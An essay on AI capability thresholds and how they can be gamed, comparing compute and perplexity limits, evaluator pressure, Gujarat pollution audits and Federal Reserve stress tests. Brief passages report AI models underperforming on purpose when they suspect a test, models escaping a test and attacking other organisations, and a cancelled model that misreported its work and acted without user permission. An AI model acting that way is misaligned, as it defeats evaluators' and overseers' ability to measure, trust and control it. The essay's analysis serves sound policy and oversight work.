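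This looks like drift rather than deliberate avoidance. Kaplan attributes much of recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to use as little computation as it could. But the law does not cover a model below the threshold, whether or not its developer meant to stay under it. Legislators could lower the threshold from time to time, and they would know sooner when to do so if companies had to publish how much computation they use.

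### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that companies should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

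Pachocki chose perplexity because he thought new and surprising abilities mostly come from better prediction, so a company could track it without guessing in advance which abilities would appear. He expected "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's scale reached about 0.68 to 0.70, but said he didn't know what they would be. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

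This measure avoids the main defect of compute thresholds, because a better training algorithm lowers the loss even if the amount of computation stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who preferred perplexity to computing power for this reason. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on.

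Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own figures, but he thought that loss had three drawbacks as a limit. The first is that it only measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal gives the numbers, with general ability scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

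| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable.

Kaplan's second objection was that a company could easily game the limit. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, a company can adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. One way is to make the model overconfident. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two possible next words, is right seven times out of ten, and always gives its preferred word a probability of 0.6. Its loss is 0.63. If the company rescales the probabilities so that the preferred word always gets 0.9, the model makes the same choices and is right just as often, but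 its loss rises to 0.76. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss).

An outside auditor could undo this trick by rescaling the probabilities again and recording the lowest loss. The auditor would find it harder to notice that a company had excluded text similar to the test from its training data.

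Kaplan also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Critics of the proposal on LessWrong disagreed about how serious the gaming problem is. Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity "very Goodhartable", since a company could surely raise it while barely hurting the abilities it cared about. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he agreed that a company could easily sabotage its result on a particular dataset. He was more concerned about fairness, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's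 do. If a sentence contains 12 units of surprise, a model that splits it into 10 tokens has a loss of 1.2 per token, while one that splits it into 15 has a loss of 0.8. Anthropic's models would therefore seem closer to a fixed limit. OpenAI staff answered that this was easy to correct and that Pachocki had not yet made a specific proposal.

Kaplan's first objection, that a loss figure leaves out reinforcement learning, is stronger than the one about gaming. Auditors with suitable access could make the figure much harder to fake, but even an honest figure would have this gap. Pachocki did allow for "other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggested. Kaplan wants companies to track general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company could game those measures too, and he proposes that auditors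 inside the companies check them.

The companies are supposed to stop at the same point under the proposed limits, so none of these limits would work if it were kept secret from them. OpenAI and Anthropic both decided to publish data that competitors could use. Pachocki acknowledged this drawback but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed it.

### Why hiding a threshold from the public doesn't stop gaming

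Secrecy prevents gaming only if the party under test doesn't know the secret. A bank regulator can hide its models from the banks because the regulator built them. An AI company writes its own threshold, so it knows the wording, the test and any cut-off. Hiding these from the public doesn't make the threshold harder for the company to game, and it leaves outsiders with less information for noticing if it does.

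The condition for keeping a promise can be adapted to show this. Let C again be the cost of the promised response and L the company's loss if people catch it cheating. Let G be the cost of distorting the test, and q the chance that someone exposes the distortion. A purely self-interested company will game the test when

G + q × L < C

Suppose that C is 100, L is 300 and G is 20, all invented numbers. If the threshold is public and q is 0.4, gaming costs 20 + 120 = 140, more than the 100 that an honest response costs. If the company keeps the threshold secret from the public, and q falls to 0.1 while G stays at 20, gaming costs 20 + 30 = 50, which is less than an honest response.

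Publication can also increase the temptation to game a threshold. Announcing that a model has crossed a public threshold may alarm customers and attract regulators. If this adds 60 to C, the cost of the safeguards, an honest response costs 160 and gaming the threshold costs 140, so the company games it after all. A company with a secret threshold could add the safeguards without the bad publicity. This is a better argument for secrecy than the usual one about aiming below the line, but it assumes that the company would add the safeguards even when nobody outside could check.

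The five routes also require different knowledge:

| Route | What the company needs to know | What would help expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Training against the test | The tested skills or questions | A new test of related skills |
| Weak elicitation | Only that a low score would be convenient | Another attempt by well-equipped testers |
| Choosing the version | How the versions differ | A test of the version in use |
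| Staying just under the line | The cut-off | The score, the cut-off and the margin of error |
| Rewording | The wording and the likely result | Dated copies of both wordings |

Only staying just under the line depends on knowing the exact cut-off.

### Keeping the secret from someone who could use it

A company could keep the test from the employees who train the model. A separate safety team would choose the questions and the cut-off, and the training team would learn the result only after finishing its work. This would prevent much accidental training on the test and stop engineers from tuning a model to pass in order to meet their own deadlines. The company would also have to withhold the details from the public until the test was over, since its engineers can read whatever it publishes.

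Keeping the threshold secret from the training team fails if the company's leaders want a low score, because they manage both the training team and the safety team. Repeated testing can also reveal the threshold. On a scale from 0 to 100, a training team that can control its score needs at most seven pass-or-fail results to locate the threshold to within a point, since each result can halve the remaining range. To prevent this, the safety team would have to limit the number of attempts or change the test between them.

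Keeping a threshold secret from competitors usually does little to prevent gaming, because a company has no reason to distort its results to avoid someone else's trigger. The exception is a trigger that depends on what competitors do. Anthropic has promised to delay certain models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match them. A rival that knew this could hide its progress in the hope that Anthropic would wait. Anthropic could avoid this by keeping the promise secret, but then nobody outside the company could hold it to the promise.

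Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and some may behave differently when they do. A public description of a test can end up in the training data and help a model recognise the test. A model trying to avoid new restrictions might then answer badly on purpose. A company can filter such pages out of its training data without hiding them from people, but this won't help if the model can search the web during the test. The test's questions and setting are more likely to give it away than the cut-off is.

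An outside evaluator can keep a secret from the whole company. If the evaluator writes the questions, chooses a sample of them and runs the test, the company no longer knows which skills to suppress. In the example with ten skills, it would have to reduce almost all of them to be confident of passing, so G rises because gaming the test now requires a weaker model instead of a trick. But the evaluator needs access to the version of the model that the company uses, and enough time and good software to draw out its abilities. Companies usually have better software for this than outsiders do. If the test runs on the company's computers, the company may be able to record the questions, so the evaluator will need new ones next time.

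An evaluator could keep its questions secret and still publish the cut-off. If a company knew that the evaluator would act at a score of 50, but not which four of the ten skills it would test, the number would be little help in gaming the test. Publishing the cut-off would also let the company plan its safeguards in advance and let the public check that the evaluator had not changed the cut-off after seeing the result.

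## Pressure on the people who judge whether a threshold is crossed

A company can avoid triggering a threshold without distorting any test if the people who interpret the results lean towards the answer it wants. Under Anthropic's old RSP, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

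Both parts of this testimony serve his interests. He led the rewrite that removed the promise to pause, and the pressure was one of his reasons for it. He also works for the company whose calls he defends. But he was well placed to know, and GovAI's list of Anthropic's justifications for the change includes the same problem, that the old policy rewarded the company for not declaring a threshold crossed.

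The pressure depends on a response that burdens the company, an uncertain measurement and a judge who needs the company's goodwill. If the response is easy, people have little reason to avoid declaring a threshold crossed. If the measurement is exact, a judge can't favor the company without lying. A judge whose salary, fees and access come from elsewhere can give an unwelcome answer without risking them. Anthropic formally judges its own thresholds, through its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

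### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for the range in which a model might or might not have crossed a threshold, and admits that this range turned out much wider than it had expected. Its example was biology, where neither quick tests nor a long laboratory trial had settled how high the risk was.

Anthropic didn't name the trial, but the largest public one shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. About half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,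 without safety classifiers.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the core tasks could easily have been due to chance, but so few people finished those tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The difference in growing cells just missed the usual standard of statistical significance among all participants and met it among regular attenders. People with AI also got further through the procedures and led at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

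A company that wanted to keep its model below a threshold could accurately cite the trial's completion rates, while a critic who wanted stronger safeguards could just as accurately cite its cell culture results. The researchers avoided having to choose between the two by registering completion of the core tasks as their main outcome before the trial began. After the trial, they lowered the standard for producing virus to a fifth of its original level because the original was impractical. They didn't yet know which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have aimed the change at a particular result. An AI company could likewise have its staff settle arguments about method before they see the model's score.

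Good evidence also arrives too late for decisions made before a release. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, pointed out in a personal post for METR (2026) that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out during the trial. People who judge a model before its release have to use quicker, weaker evidence, which leaves more room for pressure to affect their judgment.

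### Choosing among defensible methods

Suppose a model's true capability is 52 and the threshold is 50. Testers have five defensible methods for measuring capability. Each gives the true value plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of readings fall within 5 points of the true value.

Each method gives a reading below 50 about 34 percent of the time. The chance that all five readings are 50 or higher is 0.655⁵, or about 12 percent, so at least one is below 50 about 88 percent of the time. The lowest of the five readings averages about 46.

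A company that runs all five methods and relies on the lowest reading will usually clear this model without falsifying any number, although the model has crossed the threshold. If the company used the average of the five instead, it would clear the model only about 19 percent of the time. Real methods often share faults, so picking the lowest reading helps the company less. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance that the lowest reading is below 50 would fall back to 34 percent.

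This can happen without any intent to cheat. Testers who get an alarming result may look for a fault in the method, and they will often find one because every method has faults. They may not look as hard after a reassuring result. METR found a small mistake in Anthropic's first Risk Report that more even checking might have caught. The company had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one. One miscounted answer doesn't show bias, and METR agreed with the report's conclusion. But it agreed only because of evidence from outside the report, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

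Even if the company published the threshold of 50, readers could not tell whether it had chosen its method selectively unless they knew beforehand which methods it planned to use and saw all five results afterwards.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on evaluators who depend on those they evaluate comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 plants.

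Under the old arrangement, auditors placed 73 percent of plants just under the limit for airborne particles (75 to 100 percent of it). When engineers from independent colleges repeated the measurements, only 19 percent of plants were in that range. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many auditors had probably skipped some measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly.

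For about half the plants, the researchers and the regulator changed the auditors' position:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20 percent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

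Under the new arrangement, the share of plants that auditors placed just under the particle limit fell from 73 to 39 percent. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within its limit, and the reforms cut these false reports by about 80 percent. The plants then polluted less. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues put the drop in pollution at 28 percent and noted that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

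Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the plant had neither chosen nor paid them. This suggests that the improvement came from the new arrangement rather than from hiring more honest people. Under the new arrangement, auditors still placed 39 percent of the plants in a range where the engineers found only 14 percent.

The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Under the old rules, auditors could already lose their certification for false reports and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Neither rule had done much good while plants chose and paid their auditors.

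Auditors in both groups knew the limit, so hiding it was not necessary to make them much more honest. The experiment did not test a secret limit. If the limit had been secret, auditors could not have aimed just below it, but they could still have reported very low pollution everywhere.

### Where the comparison fails

Pollution is much easier to remeasure than a model's capabilities. In Gujarat, the engineers typically repeated the auditor's measurements about ten days later, using the same methods at the same places. Two honest teams can get very different results from the same AI model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. A gap between their scores therefore doesn't show that either team slanted its report, and it is hard to pay evaluators for accuracy without a trusted reference value.

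Random assignment also needs a pool of evaluators. The Gujarat experiment involved 42 auditing firms in its first year, whereas few organisations can competently test whether a model would help with a novel biological weapon. Gujarat's regulator also acted on unfavourable reports. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the water or electricity of roughly one plant in ten.

AI evaluators need access as well as money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may examine their models and what kind of access they get, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A central fund would not remove this dependence if the company could still deny an evaluator future access.

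AI companies also make the final decision themselves, while Gujarat's auditors were at least outsiders. A credit rating agency that Duflo and colleagues mention may be a closer comparison. Its internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. That would support separating the people who judge a threshold from those responsible for the release.

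Nothing suggests that AI evaluators invent readings, as some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did. The experiment is good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own judges can badly distort a measurement, but we can't use it to estimate how large the distortion is at AI companies.

### Rushed and overruled testing

Months before OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked other organisations, two employees warned top executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper had seen the employees' emails, so this is fairly strong evidence that executives put a release date ahead of a safety concern. But the employees' warning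 was about how safely OpenAI ran the tests, not about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The evidence about Anthropic is weaker. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that researchers and employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. The article doesn't name these people, and their fears are about future decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

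OpenAI has also stopped a release because of test results. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, shortly before its planned debut, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model completed difficult tasks better than its predecessors, but it was less honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission. These problems concerned the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, so the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a capability threshold. It does show that internal testers' concerns can stop the release of a valuable product. The decision was probably easier than a general pause would have been, because OpenAI could keep selling its earlier models.

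None of these reports describes executives overturning a finding that a model had crossed a threshold. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a case, especially if testers softened the finding before writing it down.

### Whether publication adds to the pressure

Publishing a threshold raises the stakes of judging whether it has been crossed. Because the old RSP was public, an unwelcome finding would have forced Anthropic to pause, invoke its exception or visibly break its commitment. Karnofsky describes this pressure for the higher thresholds, where the safeguards looked unachievable, but describes nothing similar for the less demanding ASL-3 safeguards, although that threshold was also public. This suggests that the pressure depends more on how demanding the required response is than on publicity alone.

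Publication can also help an honest tester resist a manager who wants a different method, because the tester can answer that outsiders will see the change and ask about it. This only works if the company publishes its planned tests, all the results and its reasons for setting any of them aside. The wording of a threshold gives the tester little help, because a company can choose a favourable method without changing the wording.

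A company that publishes its threshold and its promised response but keeps its methods private puts pressure on the people who judge whether the threshold has been crossed. Their verdict has large consequences, and few outsiders can see how they reached it. The company could reduce this pressure by publishing more about its methods or by making the response less burdensome. Hiding the threshold would also reduce the pressure, but mostly by making it easier for the company to ignore the verdict.

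Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Gujarat's limit was the same for all the plants, and Karnofsky's account comes from one company and one policy.

### Acting when in doubt

A company can treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it can't rule this out. The people judging the model then only have to admit that they are unsure, which is easier than declaring a product dangerous. Anthropic followed this rule when it activated ASL-3, and OpenAI did something similar with Astra. The research organisation Epoch AI thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. It found no strong evidence in the existing biology tests that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but mainly because the tests provide little evidence either way.

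The drawback is false alarms. The table returns to the five methods and adds a safer model whose true capability is 45.

| The company acts if | It misses the model at 52 | It acts on the model at 45 |
|---|---|---|
| All five readings reach 50 | 88% | Almost never |
| The average reaches 50 | 19% | 1% |
| Any reading reaches 50 | 0.5% | 58% |
| The average reaches 46 | 0.4% | 33% |

Acting on any single high reading catches nearly every dangerous model, but it restricts the safer model more than half the time. Using the average with a margin of 4 points is just as safe and causes far fewer false alarms, because it uses all the evidence. A company could publish this margin along with the threshold, so that nobody could shrink it unnoticed after seeing a score.

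Precaution is most practical when the safeguards already exist. Righetti advises companies to develop them before a trial shows that they are needed, since classifiers for weapons misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build. Having safeguards ready makes it easier to act, which reduces the pressure on the people who judge whether a threshold is crossed. But if the only adequate response is to stop development for years, a company will be tempted to deny that there is any serious doubt, and those people will be under pressure again.

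### Reporting without an automatic penalty

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety commitments instead removed most of the penalty for finding that a threshold had been crossed. Karnofsky expected that staff would find it easier to describe risks honestly if their conclusions no longer forced the company to stop.

Some later disclosures fit this prediction. In a Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the same report disclosed that the company's weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had used those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research.

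This is weak evidence that the rewrite made Anthropic more candid. The company's models became much more capable during those months, so it had more risk to report, and securities law gave it another reason to be frank in November.

Removing the penalty also removes much of the reason for having a threshold. If a company can report a dangerous capability and carry on as before, its honesty helps the public only if someone else responds. A company could keep a manageable automatic response, such as extra safeguards and an outside review, and leave any decision about a pause to its board. The testers' verdict would then have consequences, but the testers would not be deciding the company's future alone.

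### Who pays the evaluator

Proposals for AI evaluators resemble parts of the Gujarat reforms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that lawmakers require companies to fund outside evaluations without choosing the evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators who work inside a company keep full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on the outcome.

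*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors might believe future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. It suggests public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. It also notes that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies they might assess. Rotating evaluators regularly would weaken these ties, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the start.

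If companies choose their evaluators, readers should at least know how they chose them. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports disclose the selection process, the payment terms, any confidentiality agreements and possible "opinion shopping" (looking for an evaluator who will give the desired answer).

Karnofsky mentions that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as people in AI safety organisations, and that they could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. A central fund for evaluation fees would not remove these ties.

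Evaluators may also feel the opposite pressure, to find that a model has crossed a threshold, if their staff or donors already believe that AI is dangerous. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify than financial ones. Rechecking would help against bias in either direction. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, with the same version of the model and the same budget for elicitation. The two teams would sometimes disagree even if neither was biased, but if one consistently reported lower scores, that would be a reason to investigate.

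## Bank stress tests, where the regulator kept its models secret

Bank regulation is better than AI for studying secrecy, because a bank regulator can hide its methods from the firms it tests. For more than a decade, the US Federal Reserve estimated how large banks would fare in a severe recession using models it did not fully disclose. It published the models in October 2025. In September 2026 it adopted rules that let the public comment every year on the hypothetical recession and on important changes to the models.

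### How the test works

A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders. It absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. Regulators express it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. The stress test determines how much extra capital each bank needs:

1. The Federal Reserve invents a recession. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) applied to 32 banks, American unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 percent, while property and corporate debt markets come under heavy strain.
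2. The banks send in detailed data about their loans and other assets.
3. The Federal Reserve's models project each bank's revenue, losses and capital over two years.
4. The projected fall in capital sets the bank's "stress capital buffer", which it must hold on top of the ordinary minimum.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula for the buffer, which is the bank's starting capital ratio, minus the lowest ratio in the projection, plus a year of planned dividends. A bank that starts at 12 percent, falls to 9 percent in the projection and plans dividends worth 0.5 percent has a buffer of 12 − 9 + 0.5 = 3.5 percent. The buffer can't be lower than 2.5 percent. A bank that dips into its buffer has to limit its payments to shareholders.

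| Part of the test | Before 2019 | From 2019 | Proposed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession scenario | Final version public by 15 February | Same | Draft public in October for comment, final version by 15 February |
| Models | General descriptions public | Some key equations and sample loss rates also public | Full documentation public, with comment on important changes |
| Each bank's results | Public | Public | Public |

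Before 2025, a bank learned which hypothetical recession it would be tested on a few months before it got its result. It didn't know exactly how the models would estimate its loan losses in that recession.

The results were public from the start. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Michael Barr (2025) described the first test, which he saw from inside the Treasury during the 2009 financial crisis. Many analysts had warned that publishing loss estimates for each bank would be destabilising. The regulators published them anyway and told 10 of the 19 institutions to raise $75 billion in total. Nine of the ten found private investors within six months, and confidence in the banks recovered. Barr thinks the government's promise to supply capital if investors would not played a big role.

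### The case for secrecy

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models Used* (2019) explains why officials didn't want to publish every detail of the models. A bank that knew the models could change its business to improve its result without reducing its risks. If a model underestimated losses on one kind of commercial mortgage, for example, the bank could sell other loans and buy those mortgages. If several large banks did this, they would own the same assets and all lose money when the price fell.

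Officials also worried that banks might stop building their own risk models and copy the regulator's, creating a "model monoculture" in which every bank would miss the same risks as the regulator.

Barr, by then a Federal Reserve governor, gave a real example of gaming. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term "macro hedges", financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. The contracts reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but they offered little protection, because in an actual downturn a bank would have had to keep renewing them at prices it couldn't afford.

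Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges. But banks were able to buy them while the models were still secret, because they only needed to know what kind of recession to expect in the test. The episode is good evidence that banks will game a test if they can, but weaker evidence that hiding the models stops them.

Supporters of secrecy also point to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies that nearly collapsed in 2008. Their regulator had fully disclosed its stress test. According to Barr, the test became formulaic and missed the growing danger. But the regulator had also failed to keep the public model up to date. A regulator could in principle publish a model and still change it every year, but American agencies must usually invite and answer comments on a new rule before it takes effect, so publication tends to slow changes.

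### The banks' objections and the question of fairness

In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve over the secrecy. Michelle Bowman, who later led the reforms as vice chair for supervision, largely shared their complaints. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports her view that the programme had never been open enough, that its results varied too much from year to year, and that banks had no "meaningful appeals process".

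Volatility makes planning difficult. A bank deciding whether to expand its credit card business wants to know how much capital the new loans will require, but it could only guess while the models were secret. Barr notes that, under an earlier version of the test, banks complained that the uncertainty led them to hold more capital and commit to smaller payouts.

Secrecy also made errors hard to correct. A bank could ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider its buffer, and this sometimes worked. American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement* reports one successful request, which even Barr supported. But a bank that sees only its result can argue only that the number looks too high, because it can't identify a faulty equation. It also has to make this argument to the Fed, which produced the number.

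Another objection is that the secrecy was unfair. If the government imposes a costly requirement on someone, that person should be able to find out what it is, plan for it and challenge it. The banks argued that the models and scenarios worked like regulations, so the public should have had a chance to comment on them.

This argument depends on how the test result is used. Before 2020, the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's plans for paying shareholders if the bank did badly on the test. In 2020 it linked the result directly to each bank's capital requirement, partly because banks had asked for more predictability. That made the test look much more like a regulation and strengthened the case for publishing the models. Barr proposed reversing this change. Fixed rules would set the capital requirements, at a level high enough to make up for the lost buffers, and supervisors would use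 the tests to look for weaknesses. In his view, this would remove the legal reason for publishing the models.

A regulator can also treat banks fairly without telling the public everything it tells them. Some people asked the Federal Reserve to give extra information to the banks alone. It refused, and its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) set out a rule that it would tell banks nothing about the test that it didn't also tell the public. One reason was to treat the banks equally, so that a newly tested bank would know as much as one with years of experience. As KPMG summarises it, the 2025 proposal relaxed this rule by letting the Federal Reserve tell a bank more about its own results than it tells the public, provided it gave the other tested banks similar information.

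### When a secret model does more harm than good

The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams argue in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that banks game the model if they know it, but that keeping it secret may lead them to avoid investments that would be good for society because they fear failing the test.

An invented example shows when each problem matters more. A bank is considering a good lending programme and a reckless one, and would earn 10 from either. The good programme is also worth 10 to society, while the reckless one does society net harm. The regulator's model has a one in four chance of wrongly flagging the good programme as dangerous, and a one in four chance of missing the danger in the reckless one. If the model flags a programme, the bank pays a penalty.

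If the penalty is 60 and the model is secret, the bank expects 10 − ¼ × 60 = −5 from the good programme and 10 − ¾ × 60 = −35 from the reckless one. It therefore avoids both, and society gains nothing.

If the regulator publishes the model, the bank can check each programme beforehand. It goes ahead with the good programme three times out of four, which is worth 7.5 to society on average. But it also goes ahead with the reckless one the one time in four that the model misses the danger. If the reckless programme does harm of 20, the average loss is 5, and publication leaves society 2.5 better off. If the harm is 40, the average loss is 10, and publication leaves society 2.5 worse off.

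| Penalty | Harm from the reckless programme | Society's gain, secret model | Society's gain, public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 | −2.5 |

With a penalty of 20, the secret model works much better. The bank can now expect 10 − 5 = 5 from the good programme, so it takes the risk, but it still expects to lose 5 on the reckless one. In this example, secrecy works best when the penalty is between about 13 and 40. Below that range the bank gambles on the reckless programme too, and above it the bank is too frightened to lend. (The table leaves out any cost to society from the penalty itself.)

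So a regulator that worries about excessive caution can keep its model secret and either reduce the penalty or make the model more accurate so that good programmes rarely fail.

The banks reply that publishing a model makes it more accurate, because outsiders find the mistakes. If public comments cut both error rates to one in ten, publication would be worth 9 − 4 = 5 to society even when the harm is 40, up from −2.5. This assumes that people report both kinds of mistake.

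Barr doubts they will. Banks have reason to point out only the places where a model overstates their losses. Suppose a model overstates losses by 2 points on half of a bank's loans and understates them by 2 points on the other half, so its total is right. If the regulator corrects only the overstatements, the total will be 1 point too low. Academics and public interest groups can comment too, but they have less money at stake and can't see the banks' own data.

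People also disagree about whether the banks' caution is harmful. The Federal Reserve argued in 2025 that greater transparency could help banks lend more to households and businesses. Barr valued the extra capital that uncertain banks keep above their requirements, because it protects them when a real crisis doesn't resemble the test. Caution does harm when it stops a bank from making a good loan, but holding some extra capital because the test is unpredictable may be what the regulator wants.

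### From partial disclosure to public models

The Federal Reserve first tried a compromise. From 2019 it published some important equations, the main variables in each model and the range of losses predicted for groups of similar loans. It also published the models' estimated losses on portfolios of hypothetical loans. A bank could run these portfolios through its own models and compare the results without learning the full formula. The Federal Reserve started with two of the largest types of loan and planned to add two more the following year.

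An AI company that doesn't want to publish a cut-off could adapt this idea by inventing three or four sets of test results and stating which of them would make it declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Readers would learn roughly how strict the company is, and would be more likely to notice if it became more lenient.

The compromise didn't satisfy the banks. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek comments on major changes to the stress tests, citing "the evolving legal landscape" (Federal Reserve, *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework*, 2024). The banks sued the next day. The Federal Reserve published the full proposal, with documentation of all the models, on 24 October 2025. Under the proposal, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), it would publish each year's draft scenarios by 15 October and allow at least 30 days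 for comments.

Publishing a draft scenario early gives banks time to rearrange their holdings before the test. The proposal also changed the date on which the test records each bank's balance sheet. If that date falls before the draft comes out, banks can't adjust their holdings to that year's scenario, but they can still exploit what they know about the models.

Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that yearly rounds of comments would make the models rigid, that banks would concentrate in assets the models treated leniently, and that they would spend less on managing their own risks. He also complained that the Federal Reserve had published the models before asking whether it should, so the disclosure could not be undone if the comments showed it was a mistake.

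Barr's most concrete claim was that the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion had the Federal Reserve used them in 2024 or 2025. This is a criticism of the new models, not of publication, since the Federal Reserve could have published the old, stricter ones. The proposal's supporters also expected changes to the revenue model to cancel out most of the effect. Barr doubted that this offset would last, because the revenue model relied partly on the banks' own estimates. His stronger point was that the proposal acknowledged there would be more gaming but did not try to estimate how much.

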